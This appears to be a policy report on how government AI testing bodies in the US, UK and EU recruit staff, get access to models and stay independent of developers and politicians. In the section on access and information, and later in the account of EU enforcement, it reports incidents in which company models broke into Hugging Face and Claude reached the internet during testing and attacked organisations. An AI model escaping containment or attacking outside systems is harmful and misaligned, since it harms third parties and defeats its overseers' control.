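| Temporary exchange (Intergovernmental Personnel Act) | Staff of universities, nonprofits and federally funded research centres | The home institution can go on paying the salary | No company staff; usually three to six months to arrange; at most four years in one stretch |
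| Expert or consultant | Anyone | An unpaid expert can keep an outside salary | May not do the work of regular employees; federal pay stops at about $163,000 |

Temporary exchange is probably the most useful of these for a model-testing body. CAISI could borrow an evaluator from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, at whatever salary METR pays, and a charitable foundation could cover the cost. Exchange staff can lead projects and do a wide range of work. But the lender can recall them at any time, and METR would most want its people back in a crisis, when the government would also badly need them.

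The expert route lets an agency bring in company staff, but not to do what its regular employees do or to cover a staff shortage. CAISI already employs model evaluators, so its lawyers might have to narrow an outside evaluator's role until it no longer covered the work CAISI needed done.

None of these routes is fast enough for an emergency unless the agency prepares beforehand. The dispute over Fable 5 went from Amazon's discovery to an export-control order within days, while a new exchange agreement takes months. LawAI therefore proposes a national reserve corps, whose members would obtain clearances and train together in advance, then serve for short periods as special government employees. Salvador and colleagues suggest a similar reserve, starting with a $100 million programme at the Pentagon. A reserve would remove the wait for clearance in an emergency, but it is poorly suited to the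 routine testing of every new model, which needs year-round staff who remember how the previous model behaved.

An agency can also bring in visiting researchers. Smith (2026) reported in *NIST's CAISI Seeks Partners to Advance AI Action Plan Priorities* that CAISI was inviting specialists to come as federal employees, as guest researchers or through nonprofit partners. Hiring had stopped by autumn, but the Applied Systems team still took part in a National Academies programme that places research associates in government laboratories and has two application rounds a year.

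### The American hiring drive and the cuts

The Biden administration began a government-wide drive to recruit AI specialists in October 2023, and that December OPM authorised direct hire for technical AI jobs. By July 2024 the White House counted more than 200 hires. Many of them were hired to help agencies use AI, not to evaluate frontier models, but the drive showed that the government could recruit quickly when senior officials wanted it to.

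Much of this was undone in 2025, when the Trump administration pushed more than 20,000 technologists out of government, according to beSpacific's *DOJ clears way for government to hire technologists*, a digest of Nextgov's reporting. Recent recruits were among the easiest to dismiss, because federal employees have little protection during their probationary period. This gave specialists a reason to hesitate that bonus schemes don't address, since someone who gives up $1 million in stock for a two-year post needs to believe the post will last that long.

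In December 2025 the administration announced the Tech Force, with cohorts of 1,000 fellows who serve for one or two years. It drew more than 35,000 expressions of interest in its first month, about 35 for each place. These are not binding, and the programme recruits mainly early-career engineers, who earn less elsewhere than senior engineers do. Even so, the response suggests that some technologists will work for federal pay. Each cohort replaces about one in twenty of the technologists who left government in 2025. Experienced managers come from more than twenty companies, including OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, and may keep their unvested stock.

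CAISSI has struggled to keep even a director. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, but replaced Burns during onboarding with Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in the first Trump administration. A department official said it had decided to move in a different direction (The Daily Signal, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, 2026). Fall resigned after about three months (Stanciuc, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*, 2026), and the head of NIST has been acting director since. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, which would be a serious loss for such a small organisation.

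Pay explains little of this, since Burns had accepted the job before the government withdrew it. A researcher deciding whether to leave a company for CAISSI now has to consider that the person who hires them may be gone by the time they arrive.

### The EU AI Office and UK AISI

The AI Office and UK AISI recruit from overlapping pools. At least two of the office's staff moved to UK AISI in 2025. Friederike Grosse-Holz left UK AISI for the office's safety unit, which Jan Brauner also joined from Oxford and Simon Möller from Google. Good people were willing to go to Brussels, but the Commission hired them too slowly. As of autumn 2025, the safety unit still had no head.

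UK AISI has no law to enforce, which might have made it the less attractive employer, but its founders gave it other advantages. The government exempted it from much of the usual civil-service procedure so that it could work like one of the "great startups within government", as Hogarth put it to Transformer. It pays more than ordinary civil-service posts. It also hired well-known researchers early, including Geoffrey Irving from Google DeepMind and Jade Leung from OpenAI, whom later recruits could work with.

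UK AISI had all of these advantages at once, along with more money, so it is difficult to say which mattered most. Still, the Commission could copy some of them without changing EU pay scales, by shortening its hiring procedures and no longer weighing nationalities against each other. The citizenship requirement would be harder to remove.

### Does pay decide the matter?

The similarity between the American and British pay ceilings is the best evidence that pay does not decide everything. At May 2026 exchange rates, the British ceiling of £145,000 is within a few hundred dollars of the General Schedule maximum. UK AISI has recruited more than 100 technical staff under that ceiling, and many of its people turned down packages worth millions at AI companies. The British ceiling is probably less of a handicap, because technology salaries are generally lower in London than in San Francisco, where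 CAISI has one of its two offices. But this difference seems too small to explain why UK AISI has grown quickly while CAISI has no open positions.

According to the Federation of American Scientists, many leading industry researchers have sought university posts at drastically lower salaries because they want to choose their own problems and publish the results. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who feared that AI could end humanity, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, two months before any of his equity vested. He left to speak freely, so his case shows only that strong conviction can outweigh a large sum. Governments still have to persuade such people that a public post is a good way to act on their convictions.

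Government testing bodies can offer AI specialists work they could not do elsewhere. When Anthropic first announced its Mythos model, UK AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States to test it, and it published its findings six days later, neither of which a university researcher could have done. UK AISI's staff also see models from several rival companies, which no company researcher can do. This attraction depends on developers continuing to cooperate and on the freedom to publish. When CAISSI stopped publishing its assessments, it lost one of the few advantages it had over companies with more money.

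This argument has limits. Journalists interview the people who joined UK AISI and seldom meet those who turned it down, and The New York Times described recruitment as a challenge even there. Low pay may also select for particular kinds of people, such as the young, those who have already made money, and those who are unusually worried about AI. An agency can do good work with such a staff, but it also needs mid-career engineers who have mortgages and are not especially worried about AI, and it will have trouble finding them.

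A sense of mission probably attracts specialists best once pay is tolerable. Some engineers might accept $195,000 instead of $500,000 for interesting work, but fewer will accept $70,000 and a move to Brussels. If so, the EU AI Office has the strongest case for raising salaries, while CAISI would gain more from a stable director, permission to publish and a budget that lets it open positions.

### How long people stay

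Public figures on turnover among government AI specialists are scarce. A turnover rate can't be calculated from the known moves between Brussels and London or from the unspecified departures that ABC News reported at CAISSI. In the wider federal government, the problem used to be low turnover. In 2018, technology specialists over 60 outnumbered those under 30 by four to one.

Turnover is built into the newer schemes. Tech Force fellows serve one or two years, exchange staff can stay for at most four, and UK AISI recruits speak of a "tour of duty". Short stays help in a field that changes this fast, because new arrivals bring recent knowledge of how companies train models. But they leave posts empty when hiring is slow. If people stay for two years and an agency needs six months to replace each one, every post is empty for a fifth of the time. If the replacement needs a clearance that takes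 a year, the post is empty for a third of the time. An agency can avoid most of this by recruiting successors before anyone leaves, but that requires reliable funding for the next year and a director who expects to stay long enough to use it.

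## How far do regulators depend on the companies they oversee?

Even a fully staffed agency needs things that only a developer can supply, namely access to a model before its release and information about how the company trained it and how its own staff use it. The agency also needs computing power and useful tests. It can rely on companies for some of these things but not others. UK AISI, for example, designs many of its own tests but can run them on an unreleased model only if the developer agrees.

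### Access and information

Regulators need the developer's cooperation to test a closed model before release, because the developer keeps the weights (the numbers that training produces) on servers it controls. The company has to give testers an account and, if they want to measure the model's full abilities, switch off its refusals. An agency that misses this early period can still buy ordinary access after a public release and test the product, but by then criminals can buy access too.

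Information about training and internal use is harder to get without the companies' help. Querying a model will not show which tests it failed halfway through training, or what copies of it are doing inside the company. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic said that its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Both incidents happened during company tests, as Stanciuc (2026) recounts in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. Querying the companies' released products would not have revealed either incident.

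UK AISI has no legal right to information about training or internal use, so it relies on what developers choose to tell it. In their November letter to Prime Minister Burnham, its staff also wrote that AI companies were using AI to build their next models, and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. They described the extent of this as "highly uncertain" in a passage quoted in Byrne (2026), *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. Part of that uncertainty is about the future, which the companies cannot predict either. But a company's managers can at least estimate how much of their research their models already do, while the government's specialists have to ask.

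Governments are taking an interest in reports of AI incidents. President Trump's new AI task force said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). In Britain, the Cabinet Office is looking at how to identify and report near misses. Such rules could have covered the two summer break-ins. They would do less about a training method that makes a model harder to control but has not yet caused an accident.

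### Computing power and model credits

An agency that buys its own computers still depends on companies for the computing power to test closed models, because those models run on machines their developers control. Britain's national supercomputers are useful for studying open-weight models, but to test Claude, UK AISI has to use capacity that Anthropic provides or approves.

Testing frontier models can be expensive. If an agency gives a model 100 tasks, runs each one 300 times to catch rare behaviour, and spends $20 on model use per run, testing that model costs $600,000. Testing six models a year costs $3.6 million, more than a third of the $10 million that Congress appropriates for the US government's testing centre.

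A developer can cover this bill by giving the agency model credits, which work like vouchers for using its models. The credits cost the company less than their list price because it pays only for the computing, and they are hard for the agency to refuse. But they work only on that company's models, and the company can decline to renew them. Unless the two sides agree otherwise, the company can also keep a record of what the testers ask, so a secret test would not stay secret for long.

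Britain has accepted credits on a much larger scale for a different purpose. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) describes plans for an independent non-profit laboratory that will use AI to detect outbreaks earlier and speed up work on vaccines and treatments. The government is contributing £100 million. OpenAI has committed £100 million in computing and model credits, along with access to its most capable relevant models, and Anthropic has committed up to £100 million in model credits, access and technical support. None of the companies' share is cash (Stan, *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026).

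Up to two-thirds of the laboratory's announced backing consists of its backers' own products and services. The companies' £200 million is about three times UK AISI's yearly budget, but the government has not said how many years that sum covers.

The laboratory will not regulate anyone, but it is indirectly connected to oversight. It will work with Britain's medicines regulator to inform the regulation of AI-designed medicines, and it will compete with regulators for the few people who understand both biology and frontier models. Using donated AI for a vaccine project is no more suspect than using donated scanners in a hospital. Still, ministers who need OpenAI and Anthropic to keep supplying the laboratory have one more reason to avoid a quarrel with them, even if the companies ask for nothing in return.

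### Tests that the companies designed

A regulator's dependence on a company's methods is easy to overlook because it can persist even when the regulator has every document it wants. Jones (2026) reports in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that OpenAI classifies GPT-6 Astra, which it released in early September, as having a "critical" level of cyber capability. OpenAI created the scale, so a minister who repeats the word relies on the company's judgement about both where the threshold is and whether the model crosses it. An agency that used Anthropic's four criteria for judging how serious a jailbreak is would be in the same position.

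The EU also depends on companies to some extent. According to Christoph, the AI Office spent its first year working with providers and others on the code of practice for general-purpose models, and it now uses that code to decide which companies deserve more trust. Involving the providers made sense because they have run more tests on frontier models than anyone else and know which tests fail to measure anything. But a company's tests cover only the dangers it thought of, and they usually have a pass mark it expects to meet.

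Dependence on companies for test design is the kind an agency can most easily reduce on its own. UK AISI's experiment on whether models help novices write virus protocols needed a developer's model but not its test design. Agencies can also share the work of designing tests. Christoph notes that the EU, US, UK, Japan, South Korea and others belong to an international network that is working out common ways to evaluate models. If its members agree on a test, no single company will have written it.

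### The models that Britain could not test

In early September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, a model designed for cybersecurity and the life sciences, without first submitting it to UK AISI. Jones, citing the Financial Times, reports that the company had never bypassed the institute before. Anthropic released the model only to approved American organisations, and wrote that it was coordinating with the US government to extend access to more partners in the US and abroad.

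This was not a general breakdown, since UK AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release that same week, according to a Cabinet Office spokesperson in a Press Association report carried by AJ Bell, *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. When the Liberal Democrat leader asked about Mythos 5.1 in Parliament, Burnham agreed that AI posed risks to national security but said it might also help reduce them.

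On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from UK AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates American cybersecurity policy, according to Stan's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026). A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that it did not have access to Anthropic's model.

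On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had quickly dropped the request and that developers could again give the institute models before release. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, repeats the Telegraph's explanation that Narayan, the AI minister, had lobbied privately for the change. On 12 October Narayan confirmed that the institute was evaluating the latest generation of models but did not name them.

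Accounts differ on the government's role in Anthropic's decision to restrict Mythos. Butcher writes that a White House order prompted it, while Politico reported a request and said only that Anthropic appeared to have agreed. Anthropic declined to comment. The government probably did prompt the decision, because Anthropic's announcement, made about three weeks before the request became public, mentioned coordination with the government. A senior American official also told Politico that reviewing models first was the policy for "every new frontier model that comes out".

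Without access, UK AISI could not test Mythos 5.1, even with its usual budget and more than 100 technical staff. The developers' home government had asked the companies to wait. The institute had not fallen out with Anthropic, and no company had to break a contract.

The White House's request did not need legal force to work. In June the Commerce Department's export-control order led Anthropic to switch off two models for every customer, and by July the administration was deciding which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, as Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*. Anthropic was also preparing a stock market listing that could value it at $2 trillion. The company was unlikely to defy the White House in order to go ahead with British testing.

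Any testing of Opus 5.5, Sol and Luna that began after the reversal came too late to be pre-deployment testing, because by 12 October the models had been available for almost three weeks. Supporters of the voluntary system could fairly argue that it corrected the problem itself, and that only 17 days separated Politico's report from the Telegraph's. But the correction took a minister's intervention, and Britain has no guarantee that the next one will succeed.

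### How the EU can compel access

Four articles of the AI Act, which took effect for this purpose on 2 August 2026, give the EU's AI Office the legal powers that UK AISI lacks. These powers would matter if, for example, a developer reported that its new model gives hackers little help and officials in Brussels doubted it.

The office would probably begin by talking to companies. In a recent FAQ, it described "technical compliance dialogues" as its preferred first tool, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's WSGR Data Advisor. It held these dialogues throughout the year before it had any powers, and it expects them to continue and perhaps intensify.

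If the conversation does not settle the doubt, the office can use Article 91 to formally request technical documentation, summaries of the training data, model reports and other evidence of compliance. A company that ignores the request, or sends incomplete or misleading information, risks a fine even if its model turns out to be harmless.

Article 92 lets the office evaluate a model when the documents are not enough, or when its scientific panel issues a qualified alert, the Act's term for a formal warning of systemic risk. Officials can test the model themselves or appoint experts from the panel to do it. They can demand access through an API (an interface that lets one program send requests to another) or by other technical means, including the source code. They may first hold a structured dialogue with the company about its internal tests and safeguards. In the example, the panel's security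 researchers would run their own hacking tasks and compare the results with the developer's report.

If the model turns out to be dangerous or the company has broken the rules, Article 93 lets the office request that the company comply, reduce a particular risk, or restrict the model's sale, withdraw it or recall it. The company can still offer binding commitments instead. Article 101 backs the office's other powers with fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million limit matters only for companies with a turnover below €500 million.

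These powers cover access and information, but they do not give the office any tests to run. The office also needs staff who know which documents to demand.

The powers also have a limit that would have mattered in September, because the duties on developers apply only to models they have placed on the EU market. Companies have until August 2027 to bring models from before August 2025 into line. Mythos 5.1 was available only to organisations in the United States. If it was not on the EU market, the AI Office probably had no more right to access it than UK AISI did, despite its legal powers.

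### The first requests

Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said on 9 October that the first requests for information had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. The requests covered security, including whether models run in environments they cannot escape, as well as external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use the models. Virkkunen was addressing a special meeting of the scientific panel, held to discuss loss-of-control incidents and the prospect of AI improving itself, according to the European Commission.

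Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients. The Commission was looking into the summer break-ins. Constantin (2026), *'AI must remain under human direction'*, citing Euronews, reports that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily and that the AI Office had judged the documents insufficient.

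This is the closest yet to a direct comparison between asking companies for information and compelling them to provide it, since the companies, events and officials were the same in both cases. Asking was not enough for these officials, but officials who may have to defend a fine in court want more documentation than scientists who want to understand an accident, so the documents might have satisfied UK AISI.

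On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. Officials wanted to know more about the break-ins and whether they had affected any organisation based in the EU. Stanciuc quotes a spokesperson's reply that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers. So four months after the powers took effect, the office had requested information from these two companies under Article 91 but had not moved on to an evaluation, a corrective measure or a fine.

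Whether the office can go further depends partly on a legal dispute. The AI Act exempts research, and both break-ins happened during tests, so some lawyers argue that the Act does not cover them. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

The Commission seems to have the stronger argument where outsiders suffered the harm. An exemption for research makes sense while an experiment stays in the laboratory, and Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's experiment. But a court may read the exemption more literally. If it does, the EU's power to demand information will be weakest for models that a company is still testing, which are also the models outsiders know least about.

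### Why developers set limits

OpenAI and Anthropic both declined to comment on the September request, so the reasons on record come mostly from governments. The administration wanted American systems to be secure before the companies shared new models with partners. A model that finds software flaws is useful to whoever gets it first, and a few weeks' lead gives defenders time to patch them.

That reason is sound, but it applies equally to an ally like Britain. Two pilots with frontier models had already helped the British government find and fix more than a thousand potential weaknesses in its systems, according to the Cabinet Office. Delaying British testers by a month would also delay fixes like these.

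Developers also have a security concern, because every extra account or copy of a model is another way for it to leak. This is a reason to set strict conditions for testers, such as having them work on the company's premises. It is a weaker reason to shut them out, since the companies may be easier targets than the testers. Butcher reports that Geoffrey Irving, formerly UK AISI's chief scientist, told the Guardian that AI companies could not stop a hostile country from stealing their models.

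Commercial secrecy is a stronger reason to limit regulators' access to company records than to limit their testing of models. A tester who queries a model learns roughly what a customer would, but an official who reads the training records learns things a rival would pay for, and may work for that rival two years later. Confidentiality rules help, and each member of the EU's scientific panel has signed a declaration of confidentiality. On-site inspection helps more because the records never leave the building, and developers have begun to accept private evaluators on similar terms.

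Secrecy is too broad a reason for withholding records. A company has as much motive to hide a failed safety test as a clever training method, and an outsider who sees neither cannot tell which one the company is protecting. A regulator can accept that some records must stay confidential without accepting that the company alone should decide which ones.

### What cooperation can give that compulsion cannot

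Companies can choose to give public bodies access to a model before its release. UK AISI had Mythos and Fable before their release in 2026, when the AI Office could not yet compel any company to hand over a model. Anthropic also offered the EU's cybersecurity agency access to Mythos before August, while Agence Europe reported Virkkunen's assurance that access would become mandatory once the powers took effect. Under the AI Act, a demand for access generally follows a doubt, an incident or an alert, by which time the model may have millions of users.

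Companies can also be more candid when they cooperate voluntarily than when they answer formal requests. If an engineer tells UK AISI that a safeguard keeps failing, the institute cannot fine the company. The same remark in a reply to an Article 91 request could become evidence for a penalty of 3% of turnover, so a lawyer will read it first and may remove it. The AI Office's preference for dialogue suggests that its officials also see value in talking to companies before requesting information formally.

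However, a company that misleads UK AISI or leaves something out risks only its reputation if it is caught, whereas under Article 91 it risks a fine. Voluntary arrangements probably get more information from companies that already want outside scrutiny, and compulsion gets more from those that do not. A company's willingness can change with its finances or its government, so a regulator does best to ask for information first but have the power to require it.

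The evidence so far favours cooperation over compulsion. UK AISI found dozens of weaknesses in developers' safeguards without any power to compel them to cooperate, and no body with such a power has yet published anything comparable. That may change, as the AI Office has had its powers for only four months. But a law like the EU's would not have solved Britain's problem in September, when Washington asked Anthropic to wait before handing over Mythos 5.1. If Parliament had required the company to hand over the model, it could have satisfied both governments by not offering it in Britain. An agreement with the United States to give allied testers access to new models at the same time as American testers would have helped more.

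## Can regulators' technical judgement stay independent of industry and politicians?

An agency can have skilled staff, full access to a model and plenty of computing power, and still report what a company or a president wants to hear. Economists and political scientists have studied pressure from industry as regulatory capture for half a century. Political pressure has done more visible damage to CAISI, which lost two directors and its freedom to publish within about four months in 2026.

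### What counts as capture

The economist George Stigler gave the theory of regulatory capture its modern form in 1971, arguing that industries usually acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. An established firm may welcome licences or price controls because they keep new competitors out, and it can repay politicians with campaign money and jobs. Many people who warn of capture in AI similarly suspect that large developers support licensing because start-ups cannot afford the paperwork.

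*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) uses a wider definition, under which capture occurs when industry influence on policymakers produces a policy outcome that goes against the public interest. A company can therefore capture a regulator by getting rules weakened or by preventing them from being written. An agency that misses a dangerous model because its tests are poor has failed, but it has not been captured, since industry influence didn't cause the failure. Nor is it capture when a company persuades an agency to stop using a broken test, because that influence serves the public interest.

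The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss set a stricter standard of proof in their 2014 book *Preventing Regulatory Capture*. They argue that anyone who alleges capture should explain what the public interest required, show that policy moved away from it towards what the industry wanted, and show that the industry intended this and worked for it effectively enough to have plausibly caused it. They also distinguish strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than with no regulation, from weak capture, which only reduces the benefit of regulation. Weak capture is a reason to repair an agency, though people often use a charge of capture to argue for abolishing one.

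The standard for establishing regulatory capture is demanding because a rule that an industry likes may still be good, and because accusations of capture are easy to make. Wei and colleagues doubt that some of these accusations are sincere, since companies accuse their rivals of capture when it suits them.

Two European cases show how hard the standard is to meet. Developers took part in drafting the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, and Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) write in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* that successive drafts weakened it until human rights protections became optional. The drafts show that the text changed, but an accuser would still have to show that such protections belonged in a code for model developers, and that they were removed because of lobbying rather than, say, an official's view that other laws already covered the matter. The intent is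 clear in the second case, in which Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, took a stake in the French developer Mistral and lobbied for a provision that would have exempted it from requirements in the AI Act. But the Act that passed still places duties on general-purpose models, so the harm to the public is harder to establish.

### Money, outlook and information

In the kind of capture Stigler described, officials or politicians get a material reward for their help, such as a donation or a future job. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that capture can also happen without corruption, when an official sincerely believes that what is good for the leading companies is good for the country.

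Cultural capture can happen without any reward to the regulator. In 2013 the legal scholar James Kwak used the idea to explain why financial regulators sided with banks, arguing that officials identify with the people they regulate, admire their status or move in the same circles. This form of capture is the hardest to prove, because an official who adopts the industry's view may have absorbed its prejudices or learned something true.

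In informational capture, a company influences a regulator by controlling what it gets to read. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner described how companies can flood an agency with more technical material than it can assess. If a developer sent 4,000 pages at the start of a 30-day review, five reviewers who each read 100 pages a day would need eight working days, more than a third of those available, before they could run any tests. A company can also withhold information, for example by sending a summary score without the transcripts behind it. Officials will find flooding harder to complain about than withholding because it looks like cooperation.

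*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that regulatory capture is more likely where technology changes fast, companies know more than regulators and a few firms hold most of the resources. Frontier AI has all three features, which make capture easier but are not evidence that it has happened.

### What studies of the revolving door found

The movement of staff between a regulator and the industry it regulates is called the revolving door, and there are two main accounts of how it affects officials. In one, they go easy on companies because they hope to be hired. In the other, they regulate strictly, because companies want to hire people who have shown that they understand the rules and can find violations.

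The most detailed evidence for leniency comes from the US Patent and Trademark Office, where examiners decide whether to grant patents and often leave for law firms that file the applications. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) linked more than one million applications to the examiners who decided them and the firms that later hired those examiners. The office assigns applications more or less at random within each technical unit, so examiners can't simply pick the easy ones from a favoured firm.

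Patent examiners granted 12.6% to 17.6% more patents to the firms that later hired them. If an examiner would normally grant 60 of a firm's 100 applications, that is about 8 to 11 extra patents. The extra patents also seem to have been weaker, since later patents cited them 21% to 27% less often.

Tabakovic and Wollmann's results suggest that examiners favoured firms to improve their job prospects, and not simply because they admired the firms they later joined. Examiners were also more generous, by 6.2% to 11%, to firms in the same postal district as their eventual employer, which suggests that they were keeping several possible employers happy. Examiners who left the patent office had favoured firms near their old university, where many of them later found work, but those who stayed had not. The favouritism was strongest in years when firms were hiring. A tacit understanding would produce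 the same patterns as an explicit bargain.

Evidence from banking suggests the opposite. *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) uses the online CVs of about 34,000 people who had worked for American bank regulators. It compares departures to the private sector with the number of severe enforcement actions, such as orders to stop a practice or the withdrawal of deposit insurance, in each state and year. If officials went easy on banks to win jobs, fewer of them should have left for industry when enforcement was strict, but more did.

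Lucca and colleagues think this fits a "regulatory schooling" account, in which officials learn complicated rules and then sell that knowledge. The danger would then be needless complexity, because officials gain when the rules are hard to understand. Lucca and colleagues call their own test somewhat naïve because it could not show whether an individual examiner went easy on a particular bank. Banks in trouble may also hire more former regulators just because they need help.

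Tabakovic and Wollmann also cite a 2015 study by deHaan, Kedia, Koh and Rajgopal of lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial markets regulator. It found that law firms that defended companies against the SEC tended to hire its harsher prosecutors, although the pattern was not specific to the companies those prosecutors had pursued.

These results are compatible because the jobs differ. A patent examiner makes thousands of small decisions that few outsiders notice, and supervisors usually approve them without much checking. An SEC lawyer wins cases in public, where every law firm in the field can see. Toughness probably helps a career when potential employers can observe it and it demonstrates a skill they need.

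When evaluators test a frontier model, their career interests can match their duty or conflict with it. Finding a new jailbreak serves both, because it demonstrates the ability that developers pay for. The incentive changes when the evaluator thinks the jailbreak is severe, the company calls it trivial, and only a few people will ever read the rating. If the evaluator plans to look for a job next year, and only a handful of companies build such models, agreeing with the company carries no career risk, while a fight might badly damage the evaluator's prospects. Publishing ratings makes the revolving door safer, because other employers, including the company's rivals, can then see good work.

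A ban on later industry employment would remove the temptation, but Tabakovic and Wollmann caution that their findings do not justify one. A ban could put off talented people, and the prospect of a better job may make officials work harder. The recruitment concern is stronger for AI bodies, which already struggle to recruit, than for the patent office. Bank regulators also have trouble keeping people. About 88% of those who started in 1988 stayed at least three years, compared with 64% of those who started two decades later, and the better educated tended to leave sooner.

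### Capture in AI policy

Wei and colleagues conducted the best-known early study of industry influence on AI policy. In January and February 2024 they held 17 interviews with experts from government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups, most of them American. They did not contact anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose models. Each expert saw a table of ways companies can influence policy and said which mattered most.

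Experts named agenda-setting in 15 of the interviews, lobbying and similar advocacy in 13, influence over academic research in 10, the management of information in 9, and influence through the prestige of technical experts and executives in 7. Agenda-setting means deciding what the argument is about, for example by persuading officials that any rule would hand victory to China. One former congressional staffer said companies prefer to fight over technical details because they know the numbers better and can produce more of them.

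Most of the experts did not think that companies had captured American AI policy. Most feared that rules would be too weak or never arrive, and only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors. One dismissed the worry because developers had not yet made their products commercially successful. That reason no longer holds, because Anthropic is preparing a stock market listing in the trillions of dollars. Another said that barriers to entry meant little when a training run costs billions, and that argument is still reasonable.

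The interviews are evidence of what informed people believed before any government was enforcing rules on frontier models, but they can't show how often each kind of influence succeeded. Experts also disagreed about what regulation was for, naming 14 different goals. Without an agreed goal, it is hard to prove that an outcome went against the public interest.

Birhane and colleagues listed 27 mechanisms of capture, from lobbying to exaggerating what a technology can do, and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. Ten involved the revolving door, six of them in the United States, three in Britain and one in France. The choice of articles affected the count. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the 25 articles that came from the researchers' own discussions but in 3% of the 75 they sampled from Reuters. The two people who read each article initially chose exactly the same mechanisms for only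 21 of the 100, and they settled the rest by discussion. The study is a useful catalogue of tactics, but Birhane and colleagues say that it does not measure how far capture has gone. Most of the instances would not meet Carpenter and Moss's standard.

In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) examined the evidence cited in 2,664 substantial public comments on 40 American proposals and requests for information about AI. Among comments of equal length, those from businesses contained less evidence than others, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that companies use comments alone to flood agencies.

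This agrees with Wei and colleagues' interviews, where only one expert mentioned information overload and nine mentioned companies managing information, usually by withholding it. In AI, withholding information from regulators looks like a larger problem than overloading them. The study of comments could not detect withholding directly, because the most valuable evidence is internal test results that companies never cite. It also could not capture private meetings, where much of the influence occurs according to 13 of the interviews.

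### When the experts come from the companies

Frontier models are so new, and so expensive to train, that most people who have built one learned how at a handful of companies. Among the agencies' best-known recruits, Paul Christiano of CAISI used to work at OpenAI, Geoffrey Irving came to UK AISI from Google DeepMind, and Simon Möller joined the EU AI Office from Google. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees compared the situation to the nuclear industry in the 1950s, when few credible experts worked outside the industry and those who entered government could expect industry jobs afterwards.

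Former employees may favour their old company. Conflict rules already deal with much of the financial side of this by requiring evaluators to sell their shares in a company before testing its models. Loyalty and friendship are harder to regulate, but an agency with enough staff can assign a model to people who came from elsewhere. A team of four specialists cannot do this if three of them came from the same developer.

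A subtler risk is that former company researchers bring their companies' view of which dangers matter. Company safety policies and government testers both concentrate on biological weapons, hacking and loss of control. Some of Wei and colleagues' experts worried that this kind of framing crowds out other concerns, such as surveillance or the effect on workers. Shared background may explain the overlap, but governments also have their own strong reasons to fear engineered viruses and hacked power stations. Many recruits took large pay cuts because they distrusted how fast their former employers were moving, which makes simple deference unlikely. Bank examiners have been known to defer to banks, but they usually have much less of this distrust.

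Hiring only people from outside the industry would not solve the problem. Wei and colleagues and Birhane and colleagues both describe how far academic AI research depends on companies for money, computing power and collaboration, so professors may have industry ties too. An agency without anyone who has trained a large model would also have to ask the companies what its results meant, which is the dependence it was trying to avoid. The Federal Aviation Administration's reliance on Boeing's own engineers shows how dangerous such dependence can be.

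A better safeguard is to mix former company researchers with people who have worked elsewhere, such as in weapons laboratories, intelligence agencies or medicine, and to define in writing what counts as a serious finding before anyone knows which company it will hurt. An agency should also have to publish its reasons, so that a rival company, an academic or a later colleague can check them. An evaluator's past employer then matters less.

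Regulators may face pressure from other professions and industries as well as from AI developers. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* warns that groups whose income AI may threaten, such as teachers, doctors, lawyers and media companies, could press a central regulator to protect them. A regulator that blocked a legal AI tool to please lawyers would serve a private interest, as would one that cleared a dangerous model to please its developer.

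### CAISSI's year

An industry background can also be a political liability. In April 2026, the White House removed Collin Burns, formerly of Anthropic, four days after he started running CAISI. Transformer reports that people attributed this partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. At about the same time, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited two White House officials, science and technology adviser Michael Kratsios and national cyber director Sean Cairncross, to manage CAISI jointly, according to a report in The Information cited by Reuters.

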